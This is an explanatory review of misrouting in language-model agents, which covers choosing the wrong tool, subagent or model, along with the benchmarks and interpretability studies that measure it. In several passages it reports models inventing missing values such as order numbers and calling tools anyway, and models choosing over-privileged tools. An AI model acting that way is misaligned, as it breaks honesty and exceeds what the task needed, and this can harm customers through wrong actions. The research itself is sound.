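# Misrouting in language-model systems: when a request goes to the wrong tool, subagent or model

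## How a request is dispatched, and the ways dispatch goes wrong

A language model on its own produces only text, so developers connect it to things that can act or that hold information it lacks, such as a database, a payment service, or a second model with its own instructions. Dispatch is the decision to pass a request, or part of one, to one of these. Misrouting is any wrong dispatch decision, including passing on a request that the model should have answered itself and keeping one that it could not answer. Unlike an ordinary wrong answer, misrouting can have direct effects, such as cancelling somebody's order when the model picks the cancellation tool by mistake.

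### What a tool call is

A tool is a function that a developer allows a model to request. The harness, the software around the model, shows the model its tools, runs its calls and returns the results. For each tool, the model receives a name, a plain-language description and a schema that sets out the arguments the tool accepts. *Define tools*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, says these definitions go into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The model therefore has only this text about each tool, not the code behind it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself.

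A round begins when the harness sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model either answers in words or writes a structured call, for example the name `issue_refund` with the arguments `{"order": "5512", "amount": 40}`. If it writes a call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model for another round. This repeats until the model replies without a call. The model makes a new choice in each round, so a request that takes four rounds can go wrong at any of four choices.

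Skills work in much the same way. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, Claude reads only each skill's name and description at startup, which takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, and loads the full instructions when a task matches the description. A skill with a poor description can therefore go unused, however good its instructions are.

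A subagent is a model that runs in its own context, with its own tools, to do one part of a task. The main agent, or orchestrator, splits up the task and writes each subagent an instruction, called the brief. OpenAI's kit for building agents offers the model a handoff to a refund agent as another tool, named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, in which the specialist takes over the conversation, from an arrangement in which the orchestrator calls the specialist as a tool and keeps control of the reply. After a bad handoff, the customer is talking to the wrong specialist, whereas an orchestrator that called the wrong specialist as a tool can still discard the result. Delegation also needs its own measures, because the brief can be at fault as well as the choice of subagent.

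In all these cases, the model that answers the user also makes the choice. In other systems, a separate router makes it. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router from a small classifier that reads each query and, within milliseconds, picks one of eight language models to handle it, or abstains when it predicts that all eight would fail.

### Three kinds of misrouting, and two neighbours

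Suppose an online shop has a support agent with three tools. Order lookup returns the contents, price and status of an order, refund sends money back to the customer's card, and cancellation stops an order that has not shipped. The agent can also delegate to a billing subagent, which can read the card processor's records and reverse a mistaken charge. These four options are its candidate set, the options shown to a dispatcher when it chooses. A logged-in customer writes, "I was charged twice."

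The request should go to the billing subagent, because only the card records show whether the shop took the money twice, whether the customer placed two orders, or whether the second charge is a temporary hold that will lapse.

*Substitution* means the system picks a wrong option when a right one was available. Here the agent might call the refund tool straight away. If the second charge was only a hold, the customer gets back the only payment they made and keeps the goods.

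*Omission* means that the system doesn't dispatch a request at all, even though it needed one of the available tools, subagents or models. For example, the agent replies that duplicate charges usually disappear within five days, but doesn't check anything.

*Over-dispatch* means that the system calls a tool or delegates when it should have answered, asked or declined. If the customer has not logged in and gives no order number, the agent should ask for one. An agent that instead calls order lookup with an invented number has over-dispatched. Developers can also cause this error. One setting described in Anthropic's documentation forces the model to call a tool on every turn, so it cannot answer a customer who has only written "thanks" without calling one.

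These labels depend on the candidate set. If the shop removes the billing subagent from the list, none of the remaining options can check a card charge, so the agent should say so or bring in a human. Calling the refund tool is then over-dispatch, because no option on the list was right. The person or system that drew up the list may also have made a mistake, which becomes a real possibility when a system has to shortlist from thousands of tools.

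Two other failures look similar from the customer's side. The agent may choose correctly but fill in the call badly, for instance by giving the billing subagent the wrong account. Or the choice and the call may both be right, but the card processor's system times out. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong tools separately from wrong arguments. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of calls, has separate labels for a wrong tool, a tool name that does not exist, a wrong parameter value and a malformed call. For *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real tool servers, reviewers sorted failures into tool selection, tool input and interpretation of the output. Both benchmarks use a single label for picking an unsuitable tool and failing to use a suitable one, so their selection-error counts mix substitution with omission.

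Whether an error counts as a wrong choice of tool or a wrong argument depends partly on how the tools are designed. Anthropic advises developers to merge closely related tools into one tool with an "action" argument, because having fewer tools reduces confusion. If the shop merged its refund and cancellation tools this way, cancelling an order instead of refunding it would count as an argument error, and the shop's substitution rate would fall without any benefit to customers.

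### Scoring a choice

The usual way to measure dispatch is to collect requests and mark the correct option for each. That mark is the gold label. Suppose the shop's testers send the agent 100 labelled messages and get these (invented) results, with the gold labels down the side and the agent's choices across the top:

| Gold label | Order lookup | Refund | Cancellation | Billing subagent | No dispatch | Total |
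|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Refund | 2 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Billing subagent | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| No dispatch | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 37 | 24 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 100 |

The diagonal of this confusion table holds the 74 correct choices, so accuracy is 74%. Of the 26 errors, 15 are substitutions, 5 are omissions (the "no dispatch" column) and 6 are over-dispatches (the "no dispatch" row). Raw counts are misleading because substitution and omission can happen only on the 80 messages that needed an option, and over-dispatch only on the other 20. The rates are 19% for substitution, 6% for omission and 30% for over-dispatch.

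Precision and recall describe a single option. Precision is the share of an option's uses that were right, and recall is the share of the cases needing it in which the agent used it. The refund tool has a precision of 15/24, or 62.5%, so nine of the 24 refunds should not have gone out at that point. The billing subagent has a precision of 9/11 (82%) but a recall of only 9/20 (45%), because two of the 11 delegations to it were wrong and the agent missed 11 of the 20 cases that belonged to it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 58%. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for the choice of tool, and a second set of scores for the arguments.

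A test that contains only requests needing a tool cannot detect over-dispatch. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that did not. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models from 2024, skipped a needed tool at roughly similar rates, 24% and 19%. But on the tasks that needed no tool, the Llama model called one 78% of the time and the Qwen model never did.

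Gold labels record somebody's judgement of which option was right. In a counterfactual test, testers run the same request through the other options to see which succeed. For example, they might replay the 15 substitutions in the table with the labelled option and find that only the labelled option solves the problem in eight cases, both options do in four, neither does in two, and only the agent's choice does in one. The substitution would then have hurt the customer in eight cases, and the label would be wrong in one.

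Agarwal and colleagues could run this test directly because they put every query to all eight of their models. In their test set of 9,746 queries, all eight models were right on 26.9% and none was right on 14.3%, so the choice of model mattered only for the remaining 58.8%. Their router sent 6.6% of all queries to a model that failed where another would have succeeded (substitution). It abstained on 0.9% that some model could answer (omission) and sent 6.2% to a model when no model could answer them (over-dispatch). These outcomes are somewhat noisy because each model answered each query only once. In 20 repeated runs on an earlier set of models, between 10% and 22% of a model's outcomes changed at least once. The test is also partly circular. Running thousands of private tools was not feasible, so for most queries a model counted as successful if its call matched a reference call, and the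 counterfactual itself therefore depended on gold labels.

The same test can compare calling a tool with calling nothing. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that answer questions about images and can write and run code to do so. They took the questions on which each agent used its tool and asked them again with tools forbidden. DeepEyesV2 was right both times on 52.3% and wrong both times on 29.0%. It was right only with the tool on 9.3% and only without it on 9.4%, so its calls spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. For Thyme, the last two figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Judged by results, most of these calls were over-dispatch, but this finding covers only two agents and image questions that a model can often answer by looking. A support agent can't learn what is in the card processor's records without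 calling a tool. A counterfactual test of the shop's agent would also need a simulated shop, because nobody can issue a real refund and then undo it for the comparison.

### Where gold labels mislead

Counterfactual tests take a lot of resources, and most published rates of misrouting rely on gold labels alone. Gold labels can be wrong in several ways, and the most common is probably that two tools do the same job. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, describe a request for historical events on a calendar date. Five tools in the benchmark's library could answer it, but only one was labelled correct, so a system that picked any of the other four was marked wrong. To measure how common this is, they split 7,360 queries into single-tool parts, searched the library for candidates for each part, and had language models check which candidates could replace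 the labelled tool. At least one could for 67.9% of the parts, and the average query had 5.3 valid combinations of tools, only one of which the benchmark counted as correct.

They then rescored ten retrievers, the search components that shortlist tools for a model, and gave credit for any valid combination. Scores rose, which shows little because the new score is the best match over a set that always includes the original label, so it cannot fall. But the rescoring also reduced the lead that two retrievers with extra training on tool-selection data had over their untrained versions, from 6.4 points to 4.5 for the smaller model and from 7.2 to 3.8 for the larger. Between 30% and 47% of the apparent gain from training therefore came from the scoring, presumably because the retrievers had partly learned which of several identical tools the label-writers tend to name. Language models judged which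 tools were equivalent, without human labels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Other benchmarks have dealt with the problem from the start. *ETOM* (2025), for example, sorts interchangeable tools into 95 groups, checked by both models and people, and accepts any tool from the right group as correct.

Tools that do the same job can differ in quality. In *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026) sent 200 questions to three web-search services behind one shared interface. The services led to equally good answers on 85 questions, but quality differed widely on 106, and no single service was best throughout. Labelling all three services as correct would therefore hide a difference in quality on about half the questions.

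Requests that need several tools cause a different problem. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, defines tool selection accuracy as the share of steps at which the agent's tool matches the label for that step. The formula assumes that the agent takes the same steps as the label-writer. In the shop, one competent agent might look up the order before it delegates to billing, and another might delegate at once. If the label starts with billing, the first agent is scored as wrong at step one. Comparing sets of tools is more forgiving, because the agent that made the extra lookup has full recall and a precision of one half. But sets don't record the order of the calls, which can determine whether a call is right. Issuing a refund before anyone has checked the charge is a substitution, but it may be right after the billing subagent has confirmed the charge.

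Finally, a wrong choice can lead to a right answer. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, includes conversations in which the user leaves out a required detail and the model should ask for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, found that many models make up a value and call the tool anyway. On the next turn the test supplies the missing detail, the model calls again, the final state of the simulated system matches the reference, and the grading program records a pass. The researchers sorted each model output into one of four actions (call, ask, refuse, confirm) and measured how often the right action appeared anywhere in the conversation. A model from the xLAM family, trained specially for tool calling, scored 71.8% overall but asked in only 19.5% of the conversations where it should have. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose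 model of about the same size, asked in 84% of them but scored 39.4% overall. A developer who reads only the overall score would pick the xLAM model, even though it usually fails to ask for missing details. An invented order number may do no harm in a lookup, since the lookup fails and the customer then supplies the number, but it could do harm in a refund call.

A correct choice does not guarantee a correct answer either. In *TerraBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over climate and other Earth-system data, choosing the right tools correlated only moderately (0.359) with reaching the right number.

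Labels and graders can also be wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts read 496 runs from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. Some of those verdicts followed from incorrect reference answers, others from graders that accepted only one path to the goal. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose scoring the tool call, the completion of the task and the final outcome separately. Agarwal and colleagues had to correct 27% of the entries in one dataset before they could use it. They also found that, across five datasets, BFCL's checker accepted 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's outputs, while their own checker accepted 86% of the same outputs. Most of the causes they list concern arguments, such as lists in a different order or default values that the model left out, so strict matching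 of whole calls probably exaggerates argument errors more than it exaggerates misrouting.

### Misrouting among other agent failures

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws together 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers from 2023 to 2026 and groups more than sixty named kinds of error into six clusters: faulty tool calls, planning failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and measurement faults. Misrouting belongs mainly to the first cluster, but some cases fall into others. For example, an orchestrator that briefs the wrong subagent has a coordination problem, and a gold label that marks a valid tool as wrong is a measurement fault.

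The first cluster mixes wrong choices with errors of execution. ToolScan, one of the schemes in the synthesis, has seven error types, of which three concern arguments and one concerns formatting. Too few calls corresponds roughly to omission, and redundant repeated calls to over-dispatch. The nearest thing to substitution is "incorrect function names", which Albayaydh and colleagues read as names that the model invented. Another scheme, written for testing web services as tools, does list "wrong tool selected", but groups it with pointless repeated calls. The synthesis therefore cannot provide a rate for misrouting alone. As its authors acknowledge, it is also a narrative review without a pre-registered protocol, and they reproduced none of the experiments.

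Leading models are good at picking a function for a single, self-contained request, and they have improved steadily with each generation. They do worse when a task runs over several turns, and when they have to decide whether to call anything at all. If this rough picture is right, a leading model that sees "I was charged twice" and a list of four clearly described options will usually pick a sensible one. It is more likely to go wrong by making up an order number for a refund call, or by reassuring the user without checking anything.

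## Choosing among a few tools

BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, is the usual test of whether a model can pick the right tool from a short list. Each item contains a request and one or more function descriptions, and a checker compares the model's call with a reference call. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes four types of single-turn item. "Single" items offer one function, so the model cannot substitute one tool for another. "Multiple" items offer several functions and require one of them, "parallel" items require several calls at once, and "parallel multiple" items combine the two. In another set, Irrelevance, none of the functions fits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call.

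### How often models name the wrong tool

The most recent BFCL results for leading models score each call as a whole, including its arguments. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models on 309 single-turn items. With ordinary structured calls, scores ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2%, almost ten points below GPT-4o, from 2024.

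GPT-5.6-Sol is probably not worse than GPT-4o at choosing a function. Patel and colleagues also had the models write their calls as a short Python script, with the same functions and requests. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose to 82.8%, while GPT-4o's fell to 55.0% because its scripts contained faulty line breaks. Since the scores depend so much on the format of the call, they are weak evidence of how well a model chooses tools.

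Error rates are much lower when only the function's name counts. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, gave small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) 300 "multiple" items from real user requests, with roughly five functions each. Four of the models failed to name the right function on 6% to 11% of items, but got some part of the call wrong on 23% to 72%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a similar range in four other tests of small models on BFCL. Wrong choices ranged from 3% of calls (13 of 496, Gemma 3 12B) to 13% (61 of 455, Qwen3 4B).

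Leading models probably do even better, although the scores from Patel and colleagues don't isolate wrong tools. Models therefore seem to be close to the maximum score for choosing the right tool on BFCL's single-turn items. Most of the remaining failures are errors in the arguments or correct calls that the checker rejects.

### When several tools look suitable

BFCL marks one function as correct, but real lists often contain several that could do the job. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examines what determines a model's choice in such cases. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. In August and September 2026, the researchers gave five models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus) lists of two, three or five interchangeable tools. The tools on a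 list differed in only one field, such as the name, description or arguments, and they rotated the order of the tools.

A tool's position in the list often determined whether the models picked it. Given two tools that differed only in name, both for placing an order, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. Given three tools for filing a software issue, again with different names, four of the models picked the first in 79% to 96% of trials.

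The names of a tool's arguments could affect the models' choice more than the tool's position. When the researchers renamed an email tool's address field from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was renamed `receiver`. The requests supplied email addresses, and `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, so the models probably treated the tool as a poor fit. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same written description of the field.

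To compare these effects, Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each tool a score, *s* = *βx* + *γ*. Here *x* is 1 if the tool has the more common version of a field and 0 if it has the rarer one, *β* is the effect of that version, and *γ* is the effect of the tool's place in the list. The probability that the language model picks a tool is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over the whole list. In one experiment, two email tools differed in all their fields. For the four language models with precise estimates, the position effect was between 0.71 and 2.46, or odds of between 2 to 1 and 12 to 1 in favour of the tool listed first. The effect of the argument names was between 2.79 and 4.50, or odds of between 16 to 1 and 90 to 1 in favour of the tool with the more common names.

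None of those choices was an error, since either tool would have worked. In another experiment, the user asked to copy in a second person, and only one of the two tools had a field for that. All five models chose it every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. The badly named field led these current models to the wrong tool in a third to nearly half of trials. The models ran with reasoning turned off or down to a minimum, which may have made such cues more powerful.

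Some tools would work but can do more than the task requires. For example, the shop's agent might use a tool that edits orders when it only needs to read one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports large differences between models in how often this happens: 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.7% for GPT-5.2, 18.0% for Kimi K2.5, 18.6% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Stating each tool's privilege class and cost in its description halved the rate for Qwen3.5 and cut it by 69% for Kimi and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's original rate understates its tendency to choose over-privileged tools, because it ended 32.7% of the scenarios without calling any tool.

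### Whether to call, ask or decline

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how well a model decides whether to call a tool at all. The authors started with BFCL requests that can't be answered without a tool, such as requests for live data, and had a language model write two altered versions of each. One version leaves out a detail that the tool requires, so the tested model should ask for it. The other is a request for something closely related that the tool cannot do, so the tested model should say that it can't help. In the shop, an example would be a request for the courier's phone number when order lookup returns only contents, price and status. Each of the 3,652 questions has four possible responses (call, ask, decline, or answer directly), and a direct answer is always wrong because the model would have to invent it.

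GPT-4-Turbo chose the right kind of response 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%, on a sample of 300 questions. Open models from the Llama, Qwen and xLAM families scored between 43% and 51% on the full set. Size made little difference, with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters scoring within two points of one another. The Llama models called tools too often (over-dispatch). The Qwen and xLAM models were often right not to call a tool, but then made up an answer or asked a needless question because they hardly ever responded that they couldn't help. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be read as error rates for today's leading models.

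BFCL's Irrelevance set is an easier test. Its functions usually have nothing to do with the request, and any reply without a call passes, even an invented answer, so a model that never called a tool would score 100%. GPT-4-Turbo passed only 36% of these items and GPT-4o passed 84%, even though GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better on When2Call. In early 2025, Ross and colleagues described Irrelevance as starting to saturate, so a high score is weak evidence that a model declines when it should.

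Training a model to avoid unnecessary tool calls (over-dispatch) can make it miss necessary ones (omission). When Ross and colleagues added When2Call examples to the ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on When2Call rose from 48% to 68%, but its BFCL score on requests that needed a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same question, worked better. With it, the model scored 69% on When2Call and 54.0% on BFCL, and an 8-billion-parameter version improved on both tests.

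MetaTool, an older benchmark, tests both whether a model knows when to use a tool and whether it chooses the right one. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) uses the benchmark's 1,040 queries on whether a request needs a tool. The part on choosing tools has 4,287 cases and 199 tools, according to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025). In its four subtasks, models must tell similar tools apart (such as one for Sudoku and one for tic-tac-toe), pick tools to suit a type of user, recognise that no listed tool is suitable, and choose several tools for one request. The third subtask measures over-dispatch, and the first is a harder test of substitution than most BFCL items.

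Newer results on when models refrain from calling a tool come mainly from small or older open models and vary greatly, as with the Llama and Qwen models that Soni tested in ToolFailBench. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) tested two very small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 128 questions for which they should have called no tool. Neither model ever abstained, although both ran in compressed form with a single fixed prompt.

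### Attention to the right tool

It's not obvious why a model would choose the wrong tool from a short list that includes the right one. The other definitions in the prompt might cause the model to make too little use of the right one. Or the model might process the right definition properly but give it too little weight when it produces the call. Chen tried to tell these two explanations apart by measuring attention.

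A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads calculate how much information each token should take from the tokens before it. For each token and head, these weights add up to 1. Chen treated each tool's definition as one segment of the prompt, added up the weights that fell on its tokens, and averaged the totals over all heads and layers, at the positions where the model was choosing a tool. If *A* is a tool's average total, the attention margin is

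margin = *A*(right tool) − mean *A*(other tools)

Suppose the shop's agent receives the message "I was charged twice", and 4% of the last prompt token's attention goes to the billing subagent's description, 3% to refund, 2% to order lookup and 1% to cancellation. The other three average 2%, so billing's margin is 2 percentage points. Chen separately checked whether the right tool had the highest total attention, as billing does here.

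Chen ran the 300 BFCL items through Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 900 tasks. Chen calculated the probability the model gave each candidate name, adjusted for the name's length, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, rather than letting the model write its call freely. The choice was wrong on 198 tasks. In 80% of these failures, the right tool had drawn the most attention just before the choice, whereas a random guess would have picked the right tool 21% of the time. The right tool had drawn less attention than the chosen tool in only 10% of the failures.

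The 21% baseline may be too simple, because the measure adds up attention over all the tokens in a definition, so a long definition can receive more than a short one regardless of relevance. Still, 80% is far above chance, which counts against the idea that these models had mostly failed to attend to the right definition.

### Repairing the failures

Chen then tried several repairs on the same 900 tasks. Each one favoured the tool that the answer key marked as correct.

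| Repair | Failures recovered | Correct choices broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the right tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Include the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of its name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Push the model's internal state towards it | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Boost attention to its whole definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
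| Boost attention to its definition without the name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |

Changes to the prompt did little, recovering at most 23% according to Chen. Listing the right tool first fixed 36 failures and broke 36 correct choices. Interventions inside the model or at its output recovered 59% to 91%, except for the one in the last row.

Chen concludes that the fault lies in the readout, the stage that converts information about the tools into a choice. Making the right tool's definition more prominent in the prompt helped very little, which suggests the model hadn't missed it. The definition was usually getting the most attention already. Amplifying that signal inside the model did help. In a separate test with six made-up tools, boosting attention in the last quarter of the layers raised accuracy from 82% to 99% across two models, while boosting it in either of the first two quarters made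 the right choice less likely.

Several things make this conclusion uncertain. The repairs used the answer key, and steering a model strongly enough towards a known answer will correct most errors, whatever caused them. The attention boost was very strong. It added 8 to the raw score of every token in the definition, and because attention weights depend on the exponential of those scores, this multiplied the definition's weight relative to other text by e^8, or about 3,000. Moving a tool up the list is a much weaker intervention, so the gap between 18% and 91% may partly reflect strength rather than the stage at which the error arises. In the six-tool test, applying the same boost to a wrong tool made the models choose wrongly almost every time. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from making the tool's name easier to copy, since without the name the boost did more harm than good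 (last row of the table).

Chen also points out that the two strongest repairs mostly recovered the same failures. Of the failures that at least one of them recovered, 87% were recovered by both. But two unrelated repairs that each recovered 91% of failures would overlap by about 83% by chance, so this finding adds little.

A bigger problem is that most of the 198 failures seem to come from the scoring method. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 93% of the time, which leaves about 64 failures. The strong boost cut that rate to 20%. A weaker boost, of 2 instead of 8, corrected 67% of the naming failures and made 4% of the correct names wrong, but the share of calls with both the right name and the right arguments fell from 63% to 59%.

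The best evidence for Chen's account is a version of the selector that doesn't need the answer key. It takes the three most probable tools and, if the top two are close, picks whichever of the three drew the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on BFCL and by 14.9 points on a second benchmark, Seal-Tools. Attention therefore contained useful information that the name probabilities missed. But 89.9% is below the 93% that the models reached by writing freely. When Chen gave the models the selected tool as a hint and let them write the whole call, the share of fully correct calls rose by only 1.8 points, which is within the noise. In scripted multi-turn conversations from τ-bench, a test with simulated airline customers, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points.

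So the readout account is plausible for small models that have to choose by name probability, but unproven for models that write their own calls. The attention boost also worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but outside researchers can't repeat the test on closed models because it requires access to their internals.

A tool's position in the list seems to matter mostly when the tools are otherwise equally suitable. In Chen's six-tool test, the right tool received more attention at the start of the list (0.045) or the end (0.041) than in the middle (0.027), but accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues found that order mattered a great deal when the tools were interchangeable and not at all when only one had the field the user needed, provided that tool's other fields had ordinary names.

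### Reading and changing the choice from activations

Wu and colleagues looked at a model's hidden state instead, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each tool they took two or three example requests, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the results into a "tool vector". To see which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector closest to its hidden state. To steer the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

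new state = old state + *α*(*v_b* − *v_a*)

They tested this on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and a list of 15 made-up tools, usually with *α* = 0.7. Steering changed the call to the chosen target in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs. For the three strongest models, nearly all the misses occurred because steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer, so it cannot turn `get_weather` into `get_news`.

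Steering might work just by making the target's name more probable, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. So Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector that directly raises the scores of tool names. After that, steering at the last layer switched at most two of the 210 pairs. In the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in the three models they examined closely. Part of the choice is therefore already forming well before the output.

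Chen cites this work as independent evidence that tool-selection failures arise at the readout, but it shows only that researchers can change a choice inside the model, not that models usually reach the right choice internally and then fail to output it. The closest evidence for that comes from Gemma and Llama models without instruction training, whose hidden states indicated the right tool even though the models were poor at naming it in their output. The instruction-trained models that people use as agents showed the reverse, naming the right tool more often than their hidden states indicated it.

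The hidden state may also reveal no more than the topic of the request. A separate text-matching model that was given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden-state method. On lists of ten similar tools from MetaTool, where the topic helps less, the text-matching model was right 75% of the time, and the hidden-state method did worse on two of three models.

Steering was also weakest where substitution is most likely. It never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are almost parallel. With real tools from the ToolBench benchmark, it usually moved the call to the right subject area, such as finance, but reached the right tool in only about a third of pairs. On 20 τ-bench airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced an agent's own choices with the ones they read from its hidden state, and the change in success rate ranged from −30 to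 +5 points across five models. As with Chen's selector, a signal that worked on single requests was mostly a poor substitute for the model's own choice on tasks with several turns.

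## Choosing from large libraries of tools and skills

The models in the previous section mostly chose from fewer than twenty options, but an agent connected to a public skill market may have thousands. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, cite a count showing that publicly listed skills grew from 2,179 to 40,285 in under three weeks of early 2026. Developers also have to decide how much of such a large library the agent should see.

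### Choosing while working, or beforehand

In the usual design for skills, the agent's prompt includes the name and description of every skill in the library from the start of the task. The agent may open a skill at any step, but it doesn't have to. Liu and colleagues call this implicit routing because choosing a skill is never a separate step.

Explicit routing makes it a separate step. Before the agent starts, a preselector compares the request with the library and passes on a handful of skills. The agent sees only those, and still has to open the ones it wants. Liu and colleagues compared three preselectors, each limited to five skills:

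- *A language model* reads every name and description and names up to five skills.
- *Embedding similarity* needs no language model to make the choice. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The preselector returns the five skills whose numbers are closest to those of the request.
- *The hybrid method* uses both. A language model writes several short search queries, one for each ability the task seems to need. Embedding search finds candidates for each query, and the language model picks up to five from the combined pool.

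### A thousand irrelevant skills

Liu and colleagues tested implicit routing on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with files, a program that checks the result, and one to seven relevant skills. They kept the relevant skills installed and varied only the number of irrelevant ones, which they drew at random from more than 20,000 on a skill market. Three open models from 2026 (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times at each library size.

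| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of the three runs passed. With no skills installed, the models solved about 29% of tasks, so adding 1,000 irrelevant skills removed more than half of the benefit of having the right ones.

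Almost all of the decline comes from agents not opening skills they needed. With 1,000 added skills, the agents opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs. In roughly half of those runs, the irrelevant skill closely resembled a needed one that the agent had missed, as when an agent opened `pdf-reader` instead of `pdf`. Depending on the model, 76% to 89% of the skills the agents opened were the right ones.

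Stronger models had the same problem. On 37 of the tasks, the share of needed skills opened fell from 81% to 31% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76% to 49% for GPT-5.4. Opus still solved 62% of the tasks, down from 65%, so a developer who tracked only task success would hardly have noticed the drop in skill use.

A skill mostly contains advice, and a capable agent can often do the work without it, whereas the shop's agent has no substitute for the billing subagent. The rates above may therefore overstate how often agents would skip a tool they need.

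### Why the agents stop opening skills

Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens because the models can no longer find the right skills in such a long list. They gave the same models the same lists and asked them to name the relevant skills without doing the task. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, the models named 73.9% of the needed ones. GLM-5 named 82.5%, although it had opened only 20.9% while doing the task.

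This comparison makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is. Models have less reason to open a skill than to name it, because opening it takes a turn and adds text to the context. Even with no irrelevant skills in the library, the models named 98.4% of the needed skills but opened only 73.6%. As the library grew to 1,000 skills, the share they named fell by about 25 points and the share they opened fell by 46. Roughly half of the drop in skills opened therefore seems to come from the choice being harder, and the other half from having to choose while working on the task.

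A second experiment tested whether the length of the list caused the agents to miss needed skills. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the name, description and file location of every irrelevant skill with placeholders of about the same length. The agents opened 18.6% of the needed skills with the ordinary list, 63.9% with the masked list, and 73.5% with no irrelevant skills listed. Masking only the descriptions raised the share to 63.3%, and masking only the names raised it to 43.7%. These partial versions ran only once per task and model, so small differences between them mean little.

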